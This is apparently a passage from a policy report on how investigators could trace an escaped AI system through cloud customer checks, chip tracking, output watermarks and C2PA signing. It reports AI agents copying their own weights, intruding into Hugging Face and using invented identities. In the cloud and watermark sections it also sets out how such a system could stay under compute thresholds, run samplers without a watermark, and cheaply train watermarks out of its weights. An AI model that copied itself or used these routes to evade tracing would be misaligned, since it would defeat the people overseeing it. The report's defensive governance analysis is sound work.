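Other jurisdictions have mostly regulated the developers of AI models. The EU AI Act, for example, uses training compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. Egan and Heim reviewed the positions of the EU, Japan, the UK, Canada and Australia in 2023 and described AI laws and consultations, but no KYC scheme for cloud computing. The November rule still covers data centres in many of these places because it applies to American chips wherever they are.

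### Why a training threshold misses a running model

A rogue system already has a trained model and only needs to run it. Running a model is called inference, and it takes far less computing power than training. Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme.

Take a server with eight AI chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Assume that it runs all year and uses 40% of that speed. There are about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year, so the server performs

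8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^23 operations a year.

Executive Order 14110 set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, which about 1,000 of these servers would reach in a year. With newer chips 2.5 times as fast, it would take 400. But these figures assume 40% use, which applies to efficient training, and a server that generates text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. At 4% use, it would take 10,000 of the original servers.

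The number of agents that one server can run depends mainly on its memory. If each chip has 80 gigabytes (GB), the server has 640 GB. The server needs to hold only one copy of the weights, because the same copy can serve many agents, each with its own instructions and history. Each agent also needs some memory for the text it is working on. The table is based on assumed values of 5 GB per agent and one byte per parameter, with 10% of the memory set aside for other software.

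| Size of model | Memory for weights | Agents that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 27 GB | About 110 |
| 122 billion parameters | 122 GB | About 90 |
| 500 billion parameters | 500 GB | About 15 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 1,000 GB | None on one server, about 30 on two |

The models with 27 and 122 billion parameters correspond to Qwen models that copied themselves in Air and colleagues' tests. The least certain assumption is the 5 GB of memory per agent. At 1 GB each, the server could run about 450 agents on the 122-billion-parameter model, and at 20 GB only about 20. Speed is less of a constraint than memory. The larger model uses around 10 billion parameters per token and roughly two operations per parameter, so even at 4% of its computing capacity the server could produce 16,000 tokens a second. That is almost 180 a second for each of 90 agents, much faster than a person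 can read.

So 1,000 servers could run about 90,000 agents for a year before their combined work reached the threshold. Even then, nobody would notice the total unless one provider hosted all the servers or several providers compared records.

The November 2026 rule uses a different measure, the capacity available to customers from the listed countries, and allows up to 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip from the example would score 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit is about 750 chips, or 94 servers. More than 8,000 agents would fit below it. WilmerHale calls this threshold notably low, and it is low for a company that wants to train a large model. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To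 Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the rule as meant to prevent such training.

A much lower threshold would catch more rogue systems, but it would also catch many ordinary customers. To find a rogue system using a single server, a provider would have to investigate every university lab and start-up that rents one for a year. Egan and Heim advise against monitoring all AI work for this reason. They suggest combining light checks on all cloud accounts with full investigations above the training threshold. The light checks matter more for finding a rogue system, because people can often rent one server through a website without speaking to anyone, while a customer who spends tens of millions of dollars has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff anyway.

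Providers might also try to recognise a suspicious customer from how its servers use power and exchange data. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that could distinguish AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy, but the researchers had mostly run these workloads themselves, in more controlled conditions than those in a real data centre. Such methods work best for very large training runs. Even a perfect classifier could show only that a server was running a language model, which is a common reason for legitimate businesses to rent servers.

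### Front companies, resellers and hijacked machines

The 2024 proposal recognises only individuals and organisations as customers, so an AI system cannot be a customer in its own name. A beneficial owner must be an individual. If an AI were directing a company, the company would have to name a human on the form, because the form has no place to list an AI.

That person might be a willing helper, or an employee who had dealt with the system only by email and believed it was human. Either way, police would have somebody to question. This is probably the most useful thing KYC can achieve against a front company, because the person may know where the money came from even if they don't know who gave the orders.

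The name could also be invented or stolen. Models struggled with identity checks in the early tests that Grey and Segerie reported. Some agents in AISI's July 2026 incident used invented identities, but that does not show they could pass a careful document check.

Resellers weaken the checks because the company that owns the machines may never deal with the person using them. The 2024 proposal would have made US providers responsible for their foreign resellers' customer verification programmes. A small reseller has less expertise than a large cloud company and more to lose by turning away customers. The history of the Bank Secrecy Act suggests that many resellers would do little until somebody imposed a penalty.

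Chip smuggling gives some idea of how well sellers know their buyers when a lot of money is at stake. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China. In a November 2025 case, three Chinese nationals allegedly used routes through Thailand and Malaysia. If the accusations are true, intermediaries got very large quantities of chips past sellers who were already subject to export controls. Hardware sales are also easier to check than server rentals, because somebody has to ship the goods.

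The new checks on data centres would probably not be much better at finding a rogue AI. The November rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and a rogue AI has no parent company. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips concerned, also focuses on companies' nationality. ABP Live cites a report that Nvidia will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their graphics processors to Chinese companies. A data centre could answer every question about China truthfully and still have a rogue AI as a customer.

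Customer checks do not stop an AI system that takes over somebody else's account or machine, as OpenAI's agents did on their way into Hugging Face. It is unclear how often this happens, since victims may not know that an AI was responsible.

Monitoring is more likely to work here than identity checks. If the intruder starts additional servers, they appear on the real customer's bill, and the customer has good reason to complain. Using spare capacity on a server the customer already rents is harder to notice, because the customer pays by the hour and the bill stays the same. But the server would draw more power and its chips would be busier. According to Heim and colleagues, some providers already collect data of this kind, though mainly to keep their service running well.

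### What the records are good for

Suppose an engineer at a water company finds that an intruder came from an internet address belonging to a cloud provider. The provider can look up which account was using that address at the time. The name on the account turns out to be false, but the provider also has a telephone number, the digital wallet that paid the bills, and a list of internet addresses used to manage the server. The same wallet has paid for six other accounts under different names. The provider now has seven servers to investigate, but still does not know who is behind them.

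An investigation can therefore make progress without a real name. A false name helps if it appears twice, and payment details help more, since anyone who rents servers has to keep paying. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting an eight-chip server costs about $140,000 a year. A rogue system has to obtain that money and move it to the provider, and each payment creates another record at a bank, card company or cryptocurrency exchange.

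The records could also last longer than most of those AI companies hold. The 2024 proposal called for keeping them for two years, while OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep prompts for 30 days. A victim who took months to discover an intrusion might therefore still be able to trace a server.

If the intruder spread its accounts across several providers, the providers would have to compare their records. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. US competition law may limit what rivals can share, but the authorities have previously accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats. A rogue system's payment details seem similar enough to such information for an agreement to be possible.

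A provider could also help establish which model was running, because the weights are on its machines. With a court order, investigators might copy the server's storage and compare the weights with published ones. The provider could not do this routinely. Heim and colleagues explain that cloud companies normally cannot inspect their customers' code and data, and some now offer "confidential computing", which is designed to make such inspection technically impossible. If a customer used it, investigators could identify the account and the server but could not examine what was running there.

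Finally, the provider can switch the server off. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, since every provider can already do it, and mention AI systems that behave like worms as a reason to. Providers cannot currently cut off a particular model wherever it runs, for the same reason that they cannot inspect it. The provider in the example can shut down the seven accounts it has linked, but an eighth with separate payment details would keep running, as would copies at other companies.

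### Tracing chips that nobody rents out

Cloud customer verification doesn't cover people who use their own servers, but there may be records of the sale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register of AI chips so that governments could halt the training of very powerful models. The register would record each chip's chain of custody, meaning every transfer from the factory to the current owner. Sellers would check their buyers, and the chips' locations would be verified after the sale.

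A chip register is most useful to police who have already found the machine. They can read the chips' serial numbers and look up the last registered owner, who may be able to explain how the chips got there. An investigator who has seen only an intruder's network traffic has no serial number to look up. At most, the register could list people in the area who own suitable hardware, but stolen or smuggled chips would be missing or still listed under their former owner's name.

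Smaller models can also run on hardware that such a register would be unlikely to include. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model takes up around 14 GB, which fits in the memory of a good gaming graphics card.

### Measuring distance by delay

A chip could help establish its own location if the manufacturer gave it a private key that nobody could extract. A landmark, which is a server in a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this takes. The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance, and the signature shows which chip replied.

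Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives after a time *t*, the signal has had to cover the distance twice, so the chip can be no further away than

200,000 km/s × *t* / 2.

If the signal travels through fibre, a reply within 10 milliseconds (ms) puts the chip within 1,000 km. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables do not run in straight lines and the chip and network equipment take time to respond. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300,000 km/s, so a verifier who cannot be sure that the whole route is fibre should use that speed to calculate the limit.

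| Time until the reply | Maximum distance in fibre | Maximum distance by radio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km |
| 100 ms | 10,000 km | 15,000 km |

For example, if a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 ms, it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 1,800 km away. It could still be outside Singapore, since Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta are both within 1,000 km. Several landmarks can narrow the area down, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

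Delay can make a chip appear further away than it is but never closer. Passing the messages through a machine near the landmark doesn't help a smuggler, because the number still has to travel to the real chip for a signature. A slow reply is much less informative, because a chip that takes 100 ms may be on another continent or in the next town behind a congested connection. Satellite links also add delay. A chip that doesn't reply may be in storage, broken, disconnected or stolen.

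The method therefore suits export control, where the question is often whether a chip is still in roughly the right part of the world. It is less suited to finding an AI, because it doesn't show what is running on the chip or who is using it. A server hijacked by a rogue system would pass the test as long as it wasn't moved.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The Senate included its own version in the annual defence bill, as Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* explains. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December, the lawmakers whose approval the measure needed had agreed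 to put it in the final defence bill. It was not yet law then, but it has a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The House committee's text of the bill, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". This could be software, a hardware feature or a periodic inspection of the buyer's premises, so the bill does not necessarily require chips to answer signals. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, sensibly argues that inspections should be unannounced, since an owner who knows the date can move things before the inspectors arrive.

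The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarising an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster and the association have opposing interests in whether the requirements look feasible. The physics is simple enough to make Foster's account plausible, but it leaves open how well the keys would withstand an owner with physical access to the chip.

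Chip companies would also have to tell Commerce about credible signs that their products had gone to the wrong place. Commerce might then learn, for example, that several hundred chips had disappeared from a warehouse in Malaysia. Investigators looking for the hardware behind an unexplained group of AI agents could reasonably start with a missing shipment, although the more likely explanation would be a smuggler with ordinary customers.

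## Watermarks in model output

An investigator with no account, server or chip to trace may still have something the AI wrote, such as a phishing email or a ransom note. If the company running the model puts a watermark in its output, the investigator can use the text to trace the model. The watermark is a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can test for.

### How software picks the next word

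A language model produces text one token at a time, from a vocabulary that often has 50,000 tokens or more. At each step it scores every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After "The weather tomorrow will be", for example, "sunny" might have a probability of 30% and "cold" 20%.

Separate software, called the sampler, then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most text watermarks change how the sampler draws the token.

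Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a method that much later work builds on. It has four steps:

1. The sampler calculates a hash of the previous token and uses it to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The green list's share of the vocabulary, γ, is often a half.
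3. The sampler adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. It draws the next token from the resulting probabilities.

Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of each green token against each red one by e², or about 7.4. If the only candidates are one green and one red token with equal probabilities, the green token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But after "Barack", "Obama" might have a probability of 99%. Even if "Obama" is red and every alternative is green, the sampler picks it about 93% of the time. Predictable text therefore keeps its quality but carries little of the watermark.

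### Testing for the green list

The detector doesn't need the model. It rebuilds each green list from the token before and counts how many tokens in the text are green. If *T* is the number of tokens and *G* the number of green ones, the test statistic is

z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over what chance would produce. The bottom is the standard deviation of the number of green tokens in unmarked text. For a text of 200 tokens, of which 130 are green, with γ = 0.5:

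z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2

An unmarked text has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of exceeding z = 4, so a platform that checked a million human texts would flag about 30 of them. Repetition can also cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name gains a green token each time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each pair of tokens only once.

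"A Watermark for Large Language Models" tests the method on 200-token passages from OPT-1.3B, a small open model. With δ = 2, the passages had an average of 159.5 green tokens, which gives a z-score of about 8.4. The detector found 98.4% of the passages at the threshold of 4, and most of those it missed were predictable text.

Editing weakens the watermark. Suppose somebody who doesn't know the lists replaces half of the 200 tokens in the worked example. If they rewrite one continuous half, the other half keeps its surplus of 15 green tokens, and the expected z falls to about 2.1. Replacing tokens at random positions weakens the watermark more, because each green list depends on the token before. Only about a quarter of the tokens are then unchanged and still follow their original predecessor, so the expected z falls to about 1.1. Using a single green list for the whole text would keep z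 at about 2.1 here too, but an attacker could work out that list more easily.

Longer texts can make up for the editing. The table gives the expected z if 65% of the tokens are green before any edits, as in the example.

| Tokens | Unedited | One continuous half replaced | Half replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 800 | 8.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 3,200 | 17.0 | 8.5 | 4.2 |

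### Google's SynthID-Text

Google applies a watermark called SynthID-Text to the responses of its Gemini chatbot. The sampler chooses each token through a knockout tournament (Dathathri, See et al., 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*). It gives every token a random score of 0 or 1 in every round, generated from the last four tokens and a secret key.

In a three-round tournament, the sampler draws eight candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, possibly with repeats, and pairs them up. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances, with ties broken at random, and the last one left becomes the next token. Google mostly used 30 rounds in its experiments.

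Anyone with the key can recalculate a text's scores and average them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. In marked text, the winner of a first-round match between two different tokens scores 1 with probability 3/4, since it scores 0 only if both candidates do. If both candidates are the same token, the match changes nothing, so SynthID-Text also works badly when the model is nearly certain of the next word. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain.

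Averaged over all possible random scores, the standard version selects each token with the probability the model gave it. In a live test on about 20 million Gemini responses, the share of positive user ratings differed by 0.01% between marked and unmarked responses. On a smaller Google model, the tournament made text generation 0.57% slower.

Quality and speed are therefore no longer good reasons to avoid watermarks. The remaining problems are that watermarking depends on each company choosing to do it, and that rewording the text weakens the watermark. Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledged that SynthID is not a complete solution.

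### Who holds the key and what a match shows

A company can publish its detector or keep the key secret. With a public detector, a victim can check a suspicious email without asking anyone, but an AI evading detection can run the same detector and edit its text until the result is negative. If the key is secret, the victim has to ask the company to check the text, and may have to ask several companies if they don't know which model wrote it.

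Some researchers want to make watermarks cryptographically undetectable, meaning that nobody without the key can distinguish watermarked output from ordinary output using a realistic amount of computing power. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents a theoretical construction that is provably undetectable under cryptographic assumptions, and a separate practical scheme. An undetectable watermark is harder to forge but not necessarily harder to remove, because an AI that suspects one can reword everything as a precaution.

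A match usually shows that the text came from a model using a particular key. This establishes the second level of attribution but not the third, because the model's customers normally share the key. A match also doesn't show that an AI sent the message, since a person could have copied the text from a chatbot. Attackers can also forge a watermark by learning its pattern from a model's marked output, so a rogue system might be able to make its messages look like those of another company's model.

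A provider could reach the third level by giving each account its own key, but it would need longer texts. If it checked one text against the keys of 10 million accounts at a threshold of z = 4, it would expect about 300 false matches. At z = 6, it would expect about 0.01, but a text with 65% green tokens needs to be about 400 tokens long to reach that threshold. A provider that still has its logs could search them for the text instead, so separate keys would be more useful after the logs had been deleted.

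### Commands, payments and network traffic

Watermarks work better in emails and reports than in most of what an agent does. A payment order contains an amount and an account number, which the sampler can't vary to embed a watermark. Ordinary programs generate most of an agent's network traffic, so the model doesn't choose what that traffic contains.

Computer code is also hard to mark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cite a standard loop that sums a list of numbers, where the first few tokens largely determine the rest. Suppose only one token in ten in an agent's commands allows a real choice, and 65% of the tokens that do are green. The others are green half the time, so the overall share is 51.5%. Reaching z = 4 then takes about 17,800 tokens, compared with about 180 for ordinary prose.

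A busy intruder may produce that many tokens. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion contained 30 tokens and only a tenth of the token pairs were new, the log would have about 53,000 usable tokens and an expected z of about 7. These numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a watermark could have helped Hugging Face identify the source. For that to work, OpenAI would have had to watermark the output of its own internal tests, and Hugging Face would have had to send the log to the major developers or have their keys.

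### Why an escaped copy produces no watermark

OpenAI was still running the models in that case. If a model copies its weights to another machine, it leaves the company's sampler behind. The weights still produce the same probabilities, but the software running them there draws tokens without a watermark. In the tests by Air and colleagues, the agents set up this software themselves.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) also points out that users of published weights control the sampling, so they can leave the watermark out. An escaped system could likewise produce unwatermarked text without breaking its developer's watermark or even knowing about it, and the developer would have no pattern to detect with its key.

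### Building a watermark into the weights

To avoid this problem, researchers have tried to change the weights so that an ordinary sampler produces marked text. One method, distillation, trains a copy of the model to imitate the probabilities the original would have with a green-list watermark. Another, GaussMark, adds a small amount of secret random noise to some of the weights.

These watermarks also have to survive changes to the model. People who download weights often compress them, train them further (fine-tuning) or blend them with those of another version (merging). In February 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues tested the available methods on Llama-2-7B, an open model. Compression did little damage to the watermarks, but none of them reliably survived both merging and fine-tuning.

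*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, July 2026) found similar damage in the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning a watermarked model on a subject such as German or mathematics weakened the watermark most in text on that subject, but also weakened it in other text.

They then made the watermark more resistant to merging by simulating merges during training. At each step, they temporarily blended the marked model with the unmarked original in random proportions, measured how far the blend was from producing the watermark, and adjusted the marked model to reduce that gap. For one common merging method, this raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. The technique was designed for merging and does not solve the problem of fine-tuning.

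*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, August 2026) changes only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into scores for the tokens. The change favours one of several green lists, depending on the meaning of the text so far, so a paraphrase tends to get a similar list. The detector compares how probable the text is under the marked and original weights. It still detected 91% of texts from Llama-2-7B and 79% from Mistral-7B after another model had paraphrased them, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

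Before any changes to the models, detectors found the watermarks in the table in about 98% or more of general English texts.

| Study | Change to the model | Text tested | Detected afterwards | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, distilled green list | Compression to 4 bits per weight | News | 98–99% | 5% |
| Same | Equal merge with the unmarked original | News | 50% | 5% |
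| Same | 2,500 steps of full training on mathematics | News | 55% | 5% |
| Same | 2,500 steps of full training on web text | News | 22% | 5% |
| Scharff and colleagues, distilled green list | Fine-tuning on one subject | The same subject | About 15–25% | 1% |
| Same | Fine-tuning on one subject | Other subjects | About 28–40% | 1% |
| Bakshi and colleagues, OpenStamp | Training to follow instructions | News | 100% | 1% |
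| Same | Training to follow instructions | Answers to instructions | 70% | 1% |

Even the weakest result in the table can be useful if an investigator has many texts. With a detection rate of 22% and a false-positive rate of 5%, one match makes the odds of a watermark only 4.4 times higher. But if 22 of 100 texts from the same intruder match, when about five would match by chance, that is very strong evidence of a watermark, provided the errors are independent and the false-positive rate holds for that kind of text.

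OpenStamp may not satisfy the last condition. Bakshi and colleagues concede that unmarked texts from different sources typically get different scores, so no single threshold guarantees a known false-positive rate. A developer also has to keep the original weights secret, because anyone with both the original and marked weights could subtract one from the other and recover the watermark. OpenStamp therefore comes too late for models whose original weights are already public. A company could mark a new model before using it, but an AI that could reach the company's servers might copy the unmarked original instead.

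Removing such a watermark by training would take little computing power. In their main attack, Bakshi and colleagues trained the models on up to 60 million tokens of web text, which weakened every method they tested, though OpenStamp held up best. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 60 million tokens takes about 2.5 × 10^18 operations, at roughly six per parameter per token. The eight-chip server in the earlier cloud example, running at 40% of its full speed, could do this in about 13 minutes. A system might also weaken its own watermark by accident while training itself for a new task.

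*MarkTune* (2025) improves on GaussMark by rewarding a model during training for producing detectable text, and claims that the watermark withstands realistic editing and attacks on the weights. *SAME* (November 2026) still warns that fine-tuning, compression and merging can affect watermarks held in weights. Most published tests use models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is uncertain how well these watermarks would last in the much larger models that are more likely to escape.

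### The case that strong watermarks are impossible

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no watermark can stop a determined attacker. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the output noticeably worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether one answer to a prompt is at least as good as another.
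- The attacker can make small random changes to an answer that often preserve its quality, and enough of these changes can lead to almost any other good answer.

The attacker starts with a marked answer, changes a few words, and keeps the change only if the answer is still as good as the original. After enough rounds, the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers to the prompt. Only a small share of these can be marked, because otherwise the detector would also flag many good answers written by people. The final text is therefore probably unmarked. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

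This attack is more powerful than paraphrasing because the attacker doesn't have to preserve the original meaning. A student who wants to hide the source of an essay, for example, only needs another essay that would get the same grade.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three watermarks in text from Llama-2-7B. A small language model suggested replacement words, and GPT-3.5 or a similar automatic judge checked the quality. The average z-score for the green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, which is too low to count as evidence of a watermark. GPT-4, which had no part in the attack, preferred the originals only slightly. However, it rated only texts from which the attack had removed the watermark, so its ratings may understate the typical loss of quality.

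The second assumption is easier to dispute. Small changes can turn one essay into another, but almost any random edit may break a working computer program, so the attacker could get stuck near the original. Zhang and colleagues reply that watermarking also depends on being able to vary the answer, so a prompt with only one good answer leaves no room for a watermark either. They also expect the balance to shift towards attackers as models improve, because better models judge quality more accurately and can follow prompts that leave less choice in the answer.

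Despite the theorem, weaker watermarks can still catch people who don't try to remove them, such as a student who pastes an essay straight from a chatbot or a spammer who doesn't reword anything. Zhang and colleagues also suggest using watermarks to keep AI-written text out of training data and to make misinformation more expensive to produce. An escaped AI system that wanted to stay hidden would be a more determined attacker, and it could use its own model to judge the quality of its changes. It would only need to remove watermarks from text produced by another provider's model, since its own text would normally have none.

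### What the law requires

Governments have begun to require marks on AI output anyway, mainly to protect the public from deception. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. The marks must be as robust as is technically feasible. The duty began on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for systems already on the market. It doesn't cover tools that only help with standard editing.

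The European Commission's code of practice for Article 50 is voluntary. Under its first draft, from December 2025, companies would combine several methods, including watermarks and signed metadata, because no single method is sufficient. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50. But the duty applies to providers of AI systems, so it is less clear what a developer that publishes only a model's weights must do.

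California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of publicly available AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. The disclosure names the provider and the version of the system, and includes the time and a unique identifier. The EU rule requires only a sign that AI generated the content. A 2025 amendment set the Act's start date at 2 August 2026. From January 2027, the amendment also bars websites that offer models for download from knowingly distributing systems that don't add the disclosure. This could affect open-weight image generators.

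China's rules for labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text. Online services must add visible labels to content that could mislead the public, and put the provider's name or code in the file's metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms that distribute content must check the metadata and label suspected AI content. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A service can leave out the visible label at a user's request, but it must then keep a record of that user for at least six months.

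| Law | Who has to act | Content covered | What the hidden mark has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generative AI systems | Text, images, audio, video | That AI generated or altered it |
| California AI Transparency Act | Developers with over a million monthly users | Images, audio, video | Provider, system version, time and identifier |
| China's labelling rules | Online services that generate or distribute content | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | That AI generated it, and the provider's name or code |

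These laws could make an honest company's output easier to recognise, but they don't require marks on an agent's commands or network traffic. They also depend on there being a company or person a regulator can fine. An AI system running its own copy of a model could ignore them. This could happen with a copy of a commercial model even if the company had complied fully with the law and marked everything its own service produced.

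## Signed content and proof of personhood

A watermark or an agent identifier works only if the AI system, or whoever runs it, adds the mark, and a rogue system has little reason to do that. The opposite strategy is to verify genuine content and real people, which doesn't require the rogue system's cooperation. Cameras sign their photographs, newsrooms sign their reports, and people prove to websites that they are people.

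PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) argues that it is very hard to show that a photo is fake but easy to show that it is real and unchanged. But proof that content is real does little to identify an AI. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) says that signing standards mainly establish that content is authentic and don't help trace misuse afterwards.

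### How C2PA signs a file

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects at Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. People usually call the standard C2PA too. Its specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, describes the manifest, a set of signed statements that travels with a file. When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera's software does the following:

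1. It writes a series of statements, called assertions. They might give the time, the camera model and whether AI was involved.
2. It calculates a hash of the image and adds it as another assertion. The hash ties the manifest to this particular image, because changing a single pixel would change the hash.
3. It calculates a hash of each assertion and lists these hashes in a summary, called the claim.
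4. It signs the claim with a private key. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the owner of the key, and sometimes a timestamp from a separate service.
5. It stores all of this in the image file.

If the photographer crops the picture, the editing software calculates a new hash and signs a new manifest that describes the crop. It keeps the camera's manifest as an "ingredient" of the new one. The file can therefore carry a record of every step, as long as every program used supports the standard.

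A validator is software that checks signed content. It first checks the signature, the timestamp and whether the certificate has been revoked, then the assertions, any ingredients and finally the image itself, in the order C2PA sets out. It also looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list. Anyone can make a certificate that says "BBC", so without the list a rogue system could sign as the BBC. Issuers join the list by passing C2PA's conformance process. Tauth Labs (2026), which sells content authentication to businesses and local governments, announced in January that it had passed.

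A picture's hash no longer matches once a website compresses the picture. According to the explainer site imgkey, a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture's appearance can survive compression and provide a looser link to the manifest. This link is less precise than a hash, and it can be used to recover a lost manifest only if somebody has kept a copy.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the claim and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since. The signer is usually a device or a program. A photographer who wants to be named needs an additional signature, which the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* treats as evidence separate from the camera's or program's signature.

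TV Tech's *The AI Dilemma* explains that the signature does not prove that the assertions are accurate, that nothing happened before the first signature, or that the signer deserves trust. A signing camera pointed at a screen showing an AI-generated video will sign the recording. A real video of an explosion can keep a valid signature even when someone posts it under the name of the wrong city.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) distinguishes provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which includes whether the file truthfully represents real events. C2PA provides evidence only of provenance, and the paper's security analysis of the standard found gaps even in that evidence.

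The standard lets a device leave parts of a file unprotected so that people can later remove private details. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves the location unprotected. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one of its pictures, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. They also replaced timestamps without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. A valid signature may therefore not protect the place or time of a recording, which are often what an investigator most wants to know.

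### How much content is signed

Leica sold the first consumer camera with C2PA in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Adobe's editing programs and several image generators also add manifests, but few of these reach the public. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, regularly checks images from a sample of mostly news websites. By July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reported manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Thirteen of the manifests were valid, one was on an image that had changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate.

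OpenAI signed six of the images, IPTC itself four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker signed any, although some of the images signed by Adobe or Canva may have started as photographs. The most common signer in this small sample makes AI images, so a manifest alone does not suggest that a picture is a photograph.

Much of the loss happens after signing. *C2PA Investigations* (2025) describes a long search for a single signed photograph online and attributes the difficulty to social media and professional publishing software, which routinely strip the metadata. Even platforms that support the standard can remove manifests when they compress uploads.

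Platforms also often fail to use the information they receive. In October 2025, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items and again got inconsistent results, although LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models.

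IPTC traced some of the remaining failures to incompatible formats. Instagram read an older kind of metadata but apparently not C2PA, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both but missed Google's manifests, which used a different version of C2PA from OpenAI's. Platforms can fix these problems, and laws that require marks on AI output give them a reason to do so. C2PA (2026) reports that TikTok has labelled over 3 billion items as AI-generated. TikTok also uses watermarks and creators' own declarations, so the figure doesn't show how many labels depended on a manifest.

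### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in August 2025, mainly for media organisations. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign images it had not taken. In PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he describes getting a valid signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. He used a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode and did not need to break any cryptography.

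Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, which stopped more cameras from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign photographs. Nikon then decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports. The revocation also removed the proof of authenticity from genuine photographs.

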